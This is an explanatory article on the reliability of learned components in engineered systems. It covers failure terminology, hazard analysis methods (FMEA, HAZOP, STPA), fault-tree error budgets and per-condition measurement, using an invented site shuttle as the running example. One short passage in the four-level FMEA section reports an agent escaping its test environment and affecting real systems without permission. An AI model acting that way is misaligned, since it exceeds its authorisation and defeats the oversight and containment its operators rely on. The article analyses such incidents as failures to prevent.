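# Reliability of learned components within engineered systems: measuring them, locating their faults and limiting their tasks

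## Learned components and the vocabulary of reliability

A learned component is a module that serves one function inside a larger engineered system and whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data. Examples include the object detector in a car, the model that forecasts demand on a power grid, and the language model that drafts replies for a customer-service desk. Most of the modules around a learned component are conventional software, made up of instructions that programmers wrote and can read. Engineers who study the reliability of learned components want to know how often they go wrong in use, how their errors affect the rest of the system, and how to keep the system dependable despite those errors.

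Work on the reliability of learned components brings together safety engineers and machine-learning researchers, who have different habits. Safety engineers are used to very small numbers. Commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, so a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Machine-learning researchers mostly work to raise average accuracy on test data. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert report from the US National Academies that quotes the aviation figure, gives as its most important finding that the two communities differ in methods, standards and culture, and must reconcile these differences before machine learning can deliver its promised benefits in safety-critical systems.

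### Where the component sits

In an automated vehicle, the modules form a stack in which each module works on the output of the one before. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw signals. A detector turns each camera image into a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes from successive images into objects with a position and a speed. A planner computes a path around those objects, and a controller converts the path into steering and braking commands.

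Real designs have more components. In the typical architecture that the National Academies reproduce, perception alone contains eight vision components, whose outputs feed modules that fuse the sensor data and locate the vehicle on a map. Engineers can build the fusion, planning and control modules by learning, by conventional methods or by a mixture of the two. The effect of an error depends on where it arises and which components lie downstream. The tracker may retain a pedestrian whom the detector misses in one image, but if the detector misses the pedestrian in every image, the planner computes a path as if the pedestrian were not there.

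A language-model pipeline is a system in which one or more language models pass text, decisions or tool calls to further steps. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant of this kind. Its retrieval step fetches a superseded procedure, and the language model presents it as current. A technician accepts the answer and does the wrong work on the machine, although no single component appears to have failed. Part of the problem is that the steps exchange free text, so later steps have no date or status to check unless the retrieval step was designed to attach one.

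### A running example: the site shuttle

In this invented example, which uses round numbers, a driverless shuttle carries staff around a large industrial site. It encounters a pedestrian on or near its path 100,000 times a year. Each encounter is one demand, meaning an occasion on which the system has to do its job. The shuttle has two separate channels, either of which can trigger the brakes without the other. One is a learned detector that looks for pedestrians in camera images. The other is a ranging sensor that measures the distance to whatever is ahead, with a short conventional program that brakes when that distance becomes too small for the current speed.

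The probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails on a demand drawn at random from actual use. If it were 1 in 10,000 for the shuttle, the site would see about ten failures in an average year. "Actual use" has a precise counterpart in the operational profile, the probability distribution of the demands that the system really meets: so many encounters at noon, so many at dusk, so many in rain. (The operational design domain, by contrast, is the stated set of conditions in which the designers intend the shuttle to run at all.)

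An error rate per image differs from a probability of failure on demand because an encounter with a pedestrian lasts several seconds and yields many images. A detector that misses the pedestrian in scattered images may still trigger the brakes in time, while one with a lower average error rate may miss a particular person in every image from first sight to impact.

### Fault, error and failure

The standard definitions come from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which grew out of more than twenty years of committee work on terminology. The service a system delivers is its behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error,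 so identifying a fault takes judgement.

Suppose hardly anyone in the shuttle detector's training images was carrying a large object. That gap is a fault, and it can lie dormant for months. When a worker then crosses with a ladder and the detector outputs an empty list, the list is an error. If the ranging sensor triggers the brakes in time, the shuttle still delivers correct service, so no failure occurs. Many errors cause no failure because a redundant part compensates for them, a later step overwrites the wrong value, or nothing uses it.

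Whether something is called a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Avižienis and colleagues treat every component as a system in its own right, so the empty list is also a failure of the detector, and that failure is a fault in the shuttle that contains it. To keep the levels apart, it helps to call a component's wrong output an error and to reserve "failure" for the whole system, unless otherwise stated.

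Under these definitions, a system can also fail while meeting its specification, if the specification described the intended function badly. This matters a great deal for learned components, because their specifications are always incomplete.

There is some dispute about how well the established reliability terms fit learned components. Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook on software products with learned parts, advises against the term "model bug" because nobody expects a model to be right on every input and a single wrong prediction is not usually a problem. This advice is compatible with the definitions above, under which one wrong output is an error. It makes sense to reserve "fault" for a defect that explains a pattern of errors, like the missing ladders, and to accept that some errors occur only because a fitted model is an approximation.

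### Reliability, and three things people confuse with it

Reliability is continuity of correct service. For a system that acts on separate demands, the natural measure of reliability is the probability of failure on demand. Pan and colleagues add that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions and documented evidence, all of which are missing from a statement such as "the detector is 99.9 percent reliable."

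**Accuracy** is the share of correct predictions on a given set of test data. Kästner describes a cancer screen in which about one patient in 2,000 has the disease. A model that always predicts "no cancer" is right more than 99.9 percent of the time, but it misses every patient with cancer, so its probability of failure on the demands that matter, the patients who have the disease, is 1.

**Capability** is what a system can do, whether or not it does it every time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 language models on two benchmarks, general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service, running every task five times. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it consistently. Across 24 months of model releases, up to mid-2026, accuracy rose quickly, while the overall reliability score improved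 moderately on customer service and barely at all on the assistant tasks. That score deliberately excludes capability. Its consistency measure rates an agent that fails a task in all five runs as highly as one that succeeds in all five, so a high score does not imply a high probability of correct service. The result does show that capability and reliability can change separately. Rabanser and colleagues also note that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when unsupervised.

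The National Academies call a system **safe** when its risk, a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, lies below the level that society tolerates in that setting. *From Models to Systems*, a chapter of Kästner's book, illustrates how safety differs from reliability with a toaster that uses a learned model to set the toasting time. The model will sometimes burn the toast, and more training data will only make this rarer. A thermal fuse, which cuts the power when it overheats, prevents a kitchen fire, so the toaster is safe even though it is still somewhat unreliable.

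A system can also be unsafe while working exactly as intended, if it meets a situation beyond its abilities. A separate road-vehicle standard, ISO 21448, covers this risk. By contrast, a shuttle that braked for every shadow would injure few pedestrians but would be useless as transport.

### Why conventional practice does not carry over unchanged

Developers of safety-critical systems have traditionally followed the V-model. They refine the requirements into a specification for each component (the left arm of the V), build the components (the bottom), then verify each component against its specification and validate the whole system against its purpose (the right arm). Learned components do not fit this model in several places.

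#### The training data serve as the specification

A programmer computing tax deductions can follow the tax code, and a colleague can check the program against it. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for a function that transcribes recorded speech. According to Kästner, developers turn to machine learning because they do not know how to specify the function. They reason inductively, from examples to a rule, whereas in conventional programming they reason deductively, from rules to results.

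The National Academies conclude that the training examples specify the component, and that this specification will always be incomplete because no one can collect every camera image paired with every lidar scan. Between the examples, safety depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training examples should receive a response between theirs. Some algorithms have difficulty meeting this assumption. The National Academies therefore ask designers to state how much training data each component needs and along which dimensions the data must vary, such as size, colour and speed for other vehicles on the road.

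Kästner thinks learned components depart less from past practice than they seem to, because formal specifications are rare in everyday software too, and engineers get by with vague documents, conversation and a lot of testing. That argument seems right for a photo album but is less reassuring for brakes, where the whole right arm of the V depends on having a specification to verify against.

#### No line of code corresponds to the fault

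If the shuttle's ranging program brakes too late, an engineer can read its code, find a wrong threshold and correct it. The detector has no comparable line of code to correct. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (2024) traces a network's decision logic to a combination of the model's structure, the training settings, the training data and the software framework that runs the training. The resulting network consists of millions or billions of numbers, and the National Academies judge that inspecting them does not reveal gaps in coverage.

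Some faults can, however, be located in the source code, because the program that builds and trains the network is ordinary code and can contain ordinary mistakes. *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024), which places root causes in the program, the framework or the data, gives the example of a developer who chose the wrong loss function (the measure of error that training minimises) and the wrong evaluation metric on two neighbouring lines. A fault in the data, such as a shortage of ladders in the training images, cannot be traced to a line of code in this way.

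#### Some errors always remain

Training adjusts the network's numbers to make the loss small, but the loss rarely reaches zero. Zero loss on the training data would still guarantee nothing about new images, because the mathematical bounds that exist depend on assumptions that don't hold in practice. The National Academies list several sources of the remaining errors. Distance, darkness and fog make images ambiguous. Annotators draw boxes in the wrong place or forget them. Training favours common cases at the expense of rare ones. Networks also pick up accidental patterns. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. The committee wants developers to test for such shortcuts specifically, because a component can score well on test data that contain the same accidental pattern.

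The report compares an error rate of 5 percent, which counts as excellent on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety standards call for in critical subsystems. The comparison is rough, because the first number is per image and the second has no stated unit; in aviation, the one-in-a-billion target counts catastrophic errors per flight hour. Classifying photographs is also a different task from stopping for a person. Still, the numbers differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, and a detector that missed the pedestrian in 5 percent of the shuttle's encounters would miss 5,000 a year. The committee considers it essentially impossible to close the gap by statistical learning alone.

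The committee therefore concludes that the rest of the system has to act under uncertainty. A vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and approach until it can. This requires each learned component to report calibrated uncertainty, so that events it rates as 99 percent likely happen 99 percent of the time.

#### Behaviour shifts with the input distribution

A component's average error rate depends on the mix of inputs it receives. Suppose the shuttle's detector encounters 100,000 pedestrians a year, 5 percent of them at dusk, and misses 1 in 1,000 by day and 1 in 50 at dusk. It then misses 95 people a year by day and 100 at dusk, 195 in all. If the site changes its working hours and the share at dusk rises to 20 percent, the total becomes 80 plus 400, or 480, even though the detector has not changed. The National Academies describe a similar problem in medicine,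 when a hospital with many veterans or rural patients uses an imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital.

Failures in conventional software also depend on which inputs arrive, but an engineer can often work out from the code which inputs will cause trouble. A learned component's weak regions are hard to see in advance, and some of them contain things that did not exist when the developers gathered the data. Systems that work in open environments will meet new kinds of vehicle or obstacle even within their intended conditions, so the committee calls for a continuing loop of detecting novelties, collecting data on them and retraining. But novelty detectors rely on features that earlier training happened to produce, so they can miss an object that is new in some other respect. According to the report, nobody can check before deployment whether the training data covered the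 variation that matters.

In language-model pipelines, both the component and its inputs may change. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence applies to the exact configuration tested, and that a new prompt, model, tool or workflow requires retesting whatever it affects.

The National Academies find that learned components fall short of safety-critical standards and that developers must redesign them to hold verified levels of accuracy across the whole range of intended conditions. This is somewhat at odds with the committee's view that substantial error is inherent in the technology. Kästner focuses more on the system, noting that software engineers have long built safe systems from unreliable components. The shuttle's ranging sensor is there to detect people the camera misses, and it helps less the more often both miss the same people.

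## Deriving the component's requirements from the hazards of the system

How good the shuttle's detector needs to be depends on what the rest of the shuttle does when the detector is wrong. Engineers therefore derive its requirements from the top down. They name the harms they want to prevent, define what counts as a failure, write down the operational design domain, analyse how the component could contribute to a failure, and give it an error budget, the highest failure rate the system can tolerate from it. The National Academies order the first steps of a safety assessment in much the same way, with hazards and risks before any requirement. In practice engineers repeat these steps, because during the analysis they find harms that nobody listed at the start.

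### Harms, hazards and failures

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) defines three terms that are useful for the first step. A loss is a harm to prevent. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, and a constraint is a condition that keeps the system out of that state. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens et al., 2026) applies these terms to a delivery drone that a neural network flies through a forest. The losses are injury or death, property damage, damage to the drone and a failed mission. One hazard is that the drone comes too close to an obstacle, and the matching constraint is a minimum separation of 0.25 metres. "The network picks a bad action" would not be a hazard, because it describes a cause inside a component rather than a state of the system.

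For the shuttle, the loss is an injured pedestrian, and the hazard is moving towards a person who is closer than the stopping distance. The relevant failure is a missed stop, which is an encounter where neither channel triggers the brakes in time. A needless stop is a separate failure with a much looser limit.

This definition determines which of the component's errors matter. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a traffic-light classifier, for which labelling a red light green is dangerous, while labelling a green light red only affects performance. For language-model pipelines, a definition that covers only wrong answers is too narrow. Pan and colleagues also count unauthorised actions and privacy breaches as failures, and they count it as a success when a system detects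 that a conclusion lacks support and refers the case to a person. By that standard, the maintenance assistant succeeds if it declines to present an undated procedure as current.

Someone must also decide how many failures are acceptable. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, and a principle from British law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. Dong and colleagues think average human performance is a promising benchmark for many systems with learned components, but they warn that records of how well human divers and remote operators perform may be missing for their own case, an underwater inspection robot. The shuttle's owners accept at most 1 missed stop in 1,000,000 encounters, or an average of one every ten years at 100,000 encounters a year.

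### Writing the operational design domain

Regulators increasingly expect a written definition of the conditions in which a system is meant to operate. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under the earlier draft, manufacturers would have to describe geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting, and other road users, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses a similar definition for any AI-based system, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) notes.

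A domain consists of attributes with permitted ranges, since nobody can list every situation. It is easy to write a domain that no sensor can check, such as "dry weather and good light" for the shuttle. Nobody can say whether a drizzly November afternoon falls inside it, so testers do not know which images to collect and the shuttle has no rule for when to stop running. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (2025) avoids this by giving every attribute a unit and a constraint. It also selects the attributes by working through hazards and fault trees, so each condition is included because it can contribute to harm. In a railway application in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), domain experts set limits on image brightness, on rotation (30 degrees either way) and on how far the part may be displaced in the image (5 millimetres).

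A better domain for the shuttle might require at least 50 lux of light at the roof sensor, less than 2 millimetres of rain an hour at the site's weather station, and a speed below 15 kilometres an hour. These limits would still leave a gap, because the roof sensor can read 400 lux while a pedestrian stands in a warehouse's deep shadow. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains that, in general, limits on the system's surroundings do not always match the limits in the data that matter to the learned component. The shuttle therefore needs a second set of limits on the images themselves, such as the contrast and the height in pixels of the smallest person the detector must find. Enforcing either set is a separate problem, especially if the component that checks the limits is itself learned and makes errors.

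The ranges also need frequencies, because the shuttle's total number of misses depends heavily on the share of encounters that happen at dusk.

### FMEA: listing the ways a component can fail

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers start from the individual components. For each one, they list the ways it can fail and record the causes and effects of each failure. To set priorities, they rate severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the ratings into a risk priority number. This number can rank a rare but fatal failure below a nuisance. A fatal failure with ratings of 10, 2 and 2 scores 40, while a nuisance with ratings of 4, 4 and 4 scores 64.

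With FMEA, engineers can quickly list the observable failures of the shuttle's detector: it can miss a person, report one who isn't there, put the box in the wrong place or respond too late. The causes are harder to fill in. For a brake pump, an engineer might write "worn seal" and specify a better seal, but for the detector, almost every entry would be "insufficient training data", which is too vague to guide data collection.

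Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, respond by analysing the process that produces the model instead of the model. They divide this process into eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback, and pair the possible failures of each step with known remedies. In the first step, developers may set the wrong priorities for data collection, and the remedy is to consult people who know the operation. A site foreman could have told the shuttle's developers that workers carry ladders. Collection may also be so slow that the seasons change before training begins. The method finds avoidable mistakes in development, but a team can carry out all eleven steps well and still produce a detector whose weak regions nobody knows.

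#### A four-level FMEA for AI systems

Pan and colleagues extend FMEA to systems in which many failures arise between the steps or in how the system acts. They distinguish four levels:

1. **Technical component.** A model makes a wrong prediction or an unsupported statement, or retrieval or a tool breaks down.
2. **Operational loop.** Each output looks plausible, but the system chooses the wrong tool, trusts stale memory, skips a check or keeps retrying.
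3. **Agentic conduct.** The system's actions violate its authorisation, or requirements such as privacy and honesty.
4. **Network and governance.** Several agents lose information in handoffs or repeat each other's errors, or the arrangements for overseeing them are weak.

A severe incident can involve all four levels. Pan and colleagues describe cybersecurity evaluations in which an agent found a way out of its test environment (level 1), continued past the boundary (level 2) and affected real systems without permission (level 3), while oversight of the environment was weak (level 4).

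Their table lists each failure mode's typical causes, the signals that reveal it and the controls that limit it. One row, at level 1, covers drift in the data or in the relationship the model has learned. The causes include new users and new sensors. The signals include errors on sentinel cases, which are fixed inputs with known answers, and the controls include targeted re-evaluation and more conservative handling of cases. Suppose the site fits the shuttle with a wider lens. Distant people then look smaller, so the detector finds them later and the camera channel brakes too late. A mannequin that staff place at a fixed distance every morning can serve as the sentinel case. The two resulting requirements are that engineers must retest the detector at long range after any camera change, and that the shuttle must run at a lower speed until they have.

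Another row covers unsafe actions, at levels 2 and 3. Suppose the maintenance assistant may also release machines for restart. Two pumps have similar names, and it releases the one that a technician is still repairing. The causes listed in the row fit this case well: an ambiguous operating procedure, excessive permissions, a mistaken target and no way to undo the action. One listed signal is a mismatch between the action and the scope of the task. The listed controls are minimal permissions, an independent gate on actions, human confirmation and rollback. Rollback is useless once the pump is turning, so the requirement has to use the other controls. A program outside the model must block the release of any machine that the open work order does not name, and the technician must confirm every release.

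The table has no column for effects or severity, which in both examples had to come from the hazards of the particular system. A team can therefore use the table as a checklist of failure modes but has to rank them itself.

### HAZOP: imagining deviations

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, concentrates on what passes between components. A team of experts takes each flow and combines its attributes, such as value or timing, with guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to imagine departures from the design. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, argue that the usual words may miss deviations peculiar to machine learning. They add "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (by an attacker) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label). Some rows for the flow from the shuttle's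 detector to its brakes might be:

| Guide word | Deviation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No | No box for a visible person carrying a ladder | The camera channel does not brake |
| More | A box for a reflection in a window | A needless stop |
| Late | The first box appears at 5 metres | Braking starts too late |
| Wrong | The box is a metre to the left | The shuttle treats the person as off its path |
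| Perturbed | A printed pattern on clothing suppresses the box | The camera channel does not brake |

In their HAZOP of the underwater robot, Dong and colleagues show how a wrong value from the object detector can cause erratic navigation and collisions with the equipment the robot is inspecting. The remedies include acoustic guidance, keeping a greater distance when the robot is uncertain, and setting a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects. The minimum reliability is the start of a component requirement, but its value still has to be specified.

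Qi and colleagues also apply the method to the training process and to the layers inside the network. The process level is useful because it covers labelling mistakes and poisoned data. The entries for the layers look more like general tuning advice, such as adding layers when the network extracts features imprecisely, and it is hard to see how to turn them into testable requirements. Qi and colleagues allow a team to stop before the layer level if it has dealt with every hazard at the higher levels.

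HAZOP shows that a missing bounding box is dangerous, but it does not identify which people will lack one. Its results also depend on which analysts take part. According to *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016), there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field, and the number of combinations grows very rapidly when analysts go into too much detail.

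Guide words at least prompt a team to consider failures beyond those it remembers. Compiling failure modes from past incidents is quicker, but it misses the rare ones. If the shuttle exactly meets its target, a three-year log has about a 74 percent chance of containing no missed stops. A team working from that log would write requirements about dirty lenses and flat batteries but not about ladders.

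### STPA: accidents in which nothing is broken

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) object that the older methods look for failures and deviations in parts or chains of events, whereas many accidents come from interactions between parts that all meet their requirements. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs registered contact with the ground. Unfolding the legs also produced false contact signals. Engineers expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it, and the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

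STPA treats safety as a control problem. Analysts draw the controllers, the processes they control and the feedback between them, then look for control actions that would be unsafe in some context. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists the usual possibilities: the controller acts when it should not, fails to act when it should, acts too early or too late, or acts for the wrong duration. The analysts then work out what could cause each unsafe action. For the lander, Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the shutdown to feedback from the legs, which led the controller to wrongly register that the lander was on the ground.

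Suppose a worker crosses the shuttle's path, both channels respond, and the shuttle brakes to a stop. The worker then steps behind a parked cart. Both channels correctly report a clear path, and the program releases the brakes after one second, as designed. The worker steps back out in front of the moving shuttle, within its stopping distance. An FMEA of the detector would not contain this case, because the detector made no error. The resulting requirement applies to the system as a whole, which must keep the shuttle at walking pace until it has passed the place where a person went out of view.

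The lander's missing requirement can itself be counted as a fault, and Avižienis and colleagues' definitions support that reading. But an engineer who checked each part against its written requirements would still have passed them all. This problem is worse for learned components, because their requirements are never complete enough for meeting them to mean much.

Leveson and Thomas also report that, in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios the traditional methods found and many more, at much lower cost. This claim deserves some caution because Leveson developed the method and the handbook refers readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) calculates that a system with 5 components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, which bears on the claim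 of lower cost.

STPA is harder to apply when the learned component is the controller. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that a network trained by trial and error maps observations straight to actions, so an analyst has no control logic to read. They divide the drone's mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and test each phase for unsafe actions under sensor noise, with up to half the view blocked, and in winds of up to 40 miles an hour. These tests can find dangerous behaviour, but they do not guarantee safety in the conditions between those tested.

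### Fault trees and the error budget

Fault tree analysis supplies the missing numbers. The analyst puts the failure at the top and works down through its possible causes. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. If the events are independent, their probabilities multiply at an AND gate. At an OR gate, small probabilities approximately add up. The shuttle's tree, leaving aside the brakes themselves, might look like this:

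```
Missed stop: at most 1 in 1,000,000
└─ AND
   ├─ Camera channel fails: at most 1 in 1,000
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ Detector misses the person: 8 in 10,000
   │     ├─ Dirt or glare blinds the camera: 1 in 10,000
   │     └─ Computer or cable fails: 1 in 10,000
   └─ Ranging channel fails: at most 1 in 1,000
```

Two channels that each fail once in 1,000 encounters will both fail in the same encounter once in 1,000,000 if their failures are independent. Nothing in the tree supports that assumption. If the ranging sensor missed one in ten of the people the detector missed, the shuttle would miss about 8 stops in 100,000, which is 80 times the target.

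Even if the detector and the ranging channel fail independently, the detector described earlier misses too many people, 195 in 100,000 encounters against a budget of 80. Excluding dusk from the domain would not be enough, since the detector still misses 100 in 100,000 by day. The designers could instead keep the detector and tighten the ranging channel's requirement to no more than about one failure in 2,150 encounters. Dong and colleagues recommend this kind of what-if calculation for finding the most practical way to divide the budget.

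Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an example from aviation. Regulators there have so far set numerical targets for hardware and relied on a rigorous development process for software. In the example, a learned component detects no-entry signs while an aircraft taxis, and its output triggers a warning to the crew. Losing the warning counts as a minor failure because the pilots also watch for signs, so the safety assessment allows a probability of 0.001 per flight hour. The fault tree allows a probability of 0.0004 per flight for missed signs. Pai halves this to 0.0002, assuming an average flight of four hours with two signs. The component confirms a sign when enough of 12 successive images contain a detection, so Pai finally converts the allowed probability into a confirmation threshold and a permitted miss rate per image.

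Leveson and Thomas doubt that such probabilities are meaningful for software, because a probability requires random events and software does not fail at random. But on Pai's account, a trained network that no longer learns always gives the same output for the same input, while its inputs arrive at random, so its wrong outputs have a definite long-run frequency. This seems right, though the budget then holds only for one operational profile. A fault tree can also omit anything the analysts did not think of. Leveson and Thomas mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

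Copying the requirement from a benchmark avoids this work, but a benchmark figure has no fixed relation to missed stops. A team might require 99 percent detection because the best published detectors find 99 percent of pedestrians in test images, but those are someone else's images. The same 1 percent miss rate could mean fewer than 80 missed people a year or as many as 1,000, depending on whether the misses are scattered across encounters or concentrated on particular people.

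## Measuring the component across its operating conditions

The fault tree allows the shuttle's camera channel to miss 1 person in 1,000 encounters. To find out whether the detector meets this limit, engineers have to measure it separately in each operating condition, then combine the results according to how often each condition occurs.

### Why one average misleads

This example assumes that the developers have retrained the detector. It leaves aside dirt and hardware faults, so the detector can use the channel's whole budget, and it counts a miss whenever the detector fails to report a person in time for the shuttle to brake. Floodlights let the shuttle run at night, including in light rain.

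| Situation | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Misses per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 0.0002 | 18 |
| Dry night | 9% | 0.002 | 18 |
| Night rain | 1% | 0.05 | 50 |
| All | 100% | 0.00086 | 86 |

The average miss rate of 0.00086 meets the budget of 0.001. But in night rain the detector misses 1 person in 20, which is 50 times the budget, so the average understates the risk to someone who works late shifts in a wet month. Night rain makes up 1 percent of encounters and accounts for more than half of all the misses.

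The average also changes with the operational profile, as it did when more encounters fell at dusk. If night rain rises to 3 percent of encounters and day falls to 88 percent, the average becomes 0.00186, almost twice the budget. If the site instead stops the shuttle in night rain, the average over the remaining encounters falls to 0.00036. The original average alone is not enough to calculate either figure.

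A useful report would therefore give the miss rate and the number of tested encounters for each situation, the total weighted by the operational profile, and the totals under other profiles that might plausibly arise. It also makes sense to set a ceiling for every single situation, since a total can absorb a terrible rate in a rare one. (How many encounters the testers need is a separate question.)

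The weights have to come from actual use, because the shuttle's training images probably contain a different mix of conditions. The shuttle can log the time, light level and rainfall at every encounter. Dong and colleagues note that developers normally balance training data so that the model does well in every category. They suggest correcting the mix with historical data from similar products, expert knowledge and simulation, and point out that estimating a profile requires no manual labelling.

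Rabanser and colleagues argue that language-model agents have no fixed operational profile, because nobody can list in advance the web pages, tools and instructions they will encounter. That seems right for a general assistant, but the operator of the maintenance assistant could log the questions technicians ask and count how many concern recently revised procedures.

### Situations with few observations

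Three situations are easy to handle, but real conditions multiply, and some hardly appear in the test data. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a separate estimate for each situation together with a measure of how little evidence supports it. Engineers divide the operational design domain along dimensions such as weather and time of day, and every combination of values is one situation. From *r* successes and *s* failures in a situation, the method computes:

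```
belief      = r / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)
estimate    = belief + prior × uncertainty
```

The prior is the success rate assumed before any data are collected, normally 0.5. Herd and colleagues call the result a guarantee for that situation, but it is an estimate with a stated uncertainty, not a guaranteed minimum. A second calculation combines these estimates into an overall one, weighting each by how often its situation occurs.

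They tried the method on an object detector trained on a large collection of driving images. Over all conditions, the detector found 65.3 percent of the labelled people. On clear days it found 65.0 percent, and on rainy nights 58.1 percent. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 people out of 22, which gives an estimate of 0.25 with an uncertainty of 0.083, compared with 0.0001 for the pooled figure. (These rates treat every labelled person as a separate trial, so they are not comparable with the shuttle's miss rates per encounter.)

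The overall guarantee came to the same 65.3 percent, as expected when the weights reflect the frequencies in the test data. Its uncertainty was about 21 times that of the pooled figure, because it includes doubt about the rare situations and about how often each situation occurs. A poor estimate for a situation with plenty of data means the detector needs improving, while high uncertainty means the situation needs more tests. The operator should probably keep the vehicle out of fog until those tests are done.

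The prior matters only where data are scarce. Moving the prior from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the fog estimate from 0.22 to 0.28 but changes the clear-day estimate only in the fourth decimal place.

Mislabelled conditions are more troublesome. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled clear-day observations as harder conditions, the estimates for those conditions became too optimistic. Their formula implies that if 10 percent of the clear-day observations were labelled as fog, the fog estimate would rise from 0.25 to about 0.63, and its uncertainty would fall below 0.005. This suggests that mislabelling can create false precision for rare situations, although Herd and colleagues conclude that it mainly blurs the differences between situations and does not have this effect. The method can split an observation between situations, but this helps only if someone knows that the conditions are in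 doubt.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The number of situations grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. Ten dimensions with three values each would give 59,049 situations, most with almost no data. Old observations count as much as new ones, so the estimates lag behind if performance drifts. The method also assumes a constant failure rate within each situation, but misses may cluster on people in dark clothing at night. The shuttle's trouble with ladders would not show up unless someone had made carried objects one of the dimensions. Other methods are needed to discover such a slice, which is a describable subset of inputs with its own error rate.

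### Dividing the input space into cells

Dong and colleagues don't rely on named situations. They divide the input space, the space of all possible inputs, into very small cells. Their measure of reliability is the probability that a classifier mislabels a random input from the operational profile:

```
λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx
```

Here I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Op(x) is the probability density of x in use. With the space divided into m cells, the integral becomes a sum:

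```
λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ
```

Opᵢ is the share of inputs that fall in cell i, and λᵢ is the error rate inside that cell. This is the same calculation as in the shuttle's table, with far more rows. It has four steps:

1. **Choose the cell size.** The method assumes that inputs with different true labels lie at least a certain distance apart. Cells smaller than that distance should each have a single true label.
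2. **Estimate the profile.** A smoothing technique turns the collected inputs into a density, which gives the share for each cell.
3. **Estimate the error rate in each cell.** The assessor draws random inputs from the cell and counts the wrong answers. A cell that contains examples with two different labels gets an error rate of 1, to be cautious.
4. **Add up.** The sum carries along the uncertainty of the estimates and yields an upper confidence bound on λ.

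In a demonstration with points on a square divided into 62,500 cells, the classifier misclassified 1.8 percent of the test data. The average error rate over all cells was 0.30 percent, but weighting the cells by the profile raised it to 0.49 percent, because inputs were most common near the boundary between the two classes, where the classifier made most of its mistakes.

Images are much harder. Each picture from Dong and colleagues' underwater robot consists of 196,608 numbers, so there are too many cells to test them all. The researchers compress each picture to 8 numbers, estimate the profile in that smaller space, and test only a random sample of cells. Their result depends on seven assumptions, including that the data represent actual use and that the estimates for different cells are independent. They concede that the independence assumption is hard to justify.

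The biggest worry is how the method treats cells that contain no labelled data. It takes the classifier's own majority answer in these cells as the truth, so if the detector overlooks people with ladders throughout such a cell, the method will record almost no errors there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong wherever a classifier has regions of very poor performance. The sum itself is sound, but for images I would not expect the resulting number to settle whether a component meets a budget of 1 in 1,000. The number also applies to single inputs, so it still needs converting into a rate per encounter.

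### Natural variation and adversarial inputs

Two images in the same cell differ only slightly. Some differences arise naturally, from sensor noise or changes in light. Others are adversarial, meaning that someone has searched for a small change that makes the component fail. Natural and adversarial differences require different measurements.

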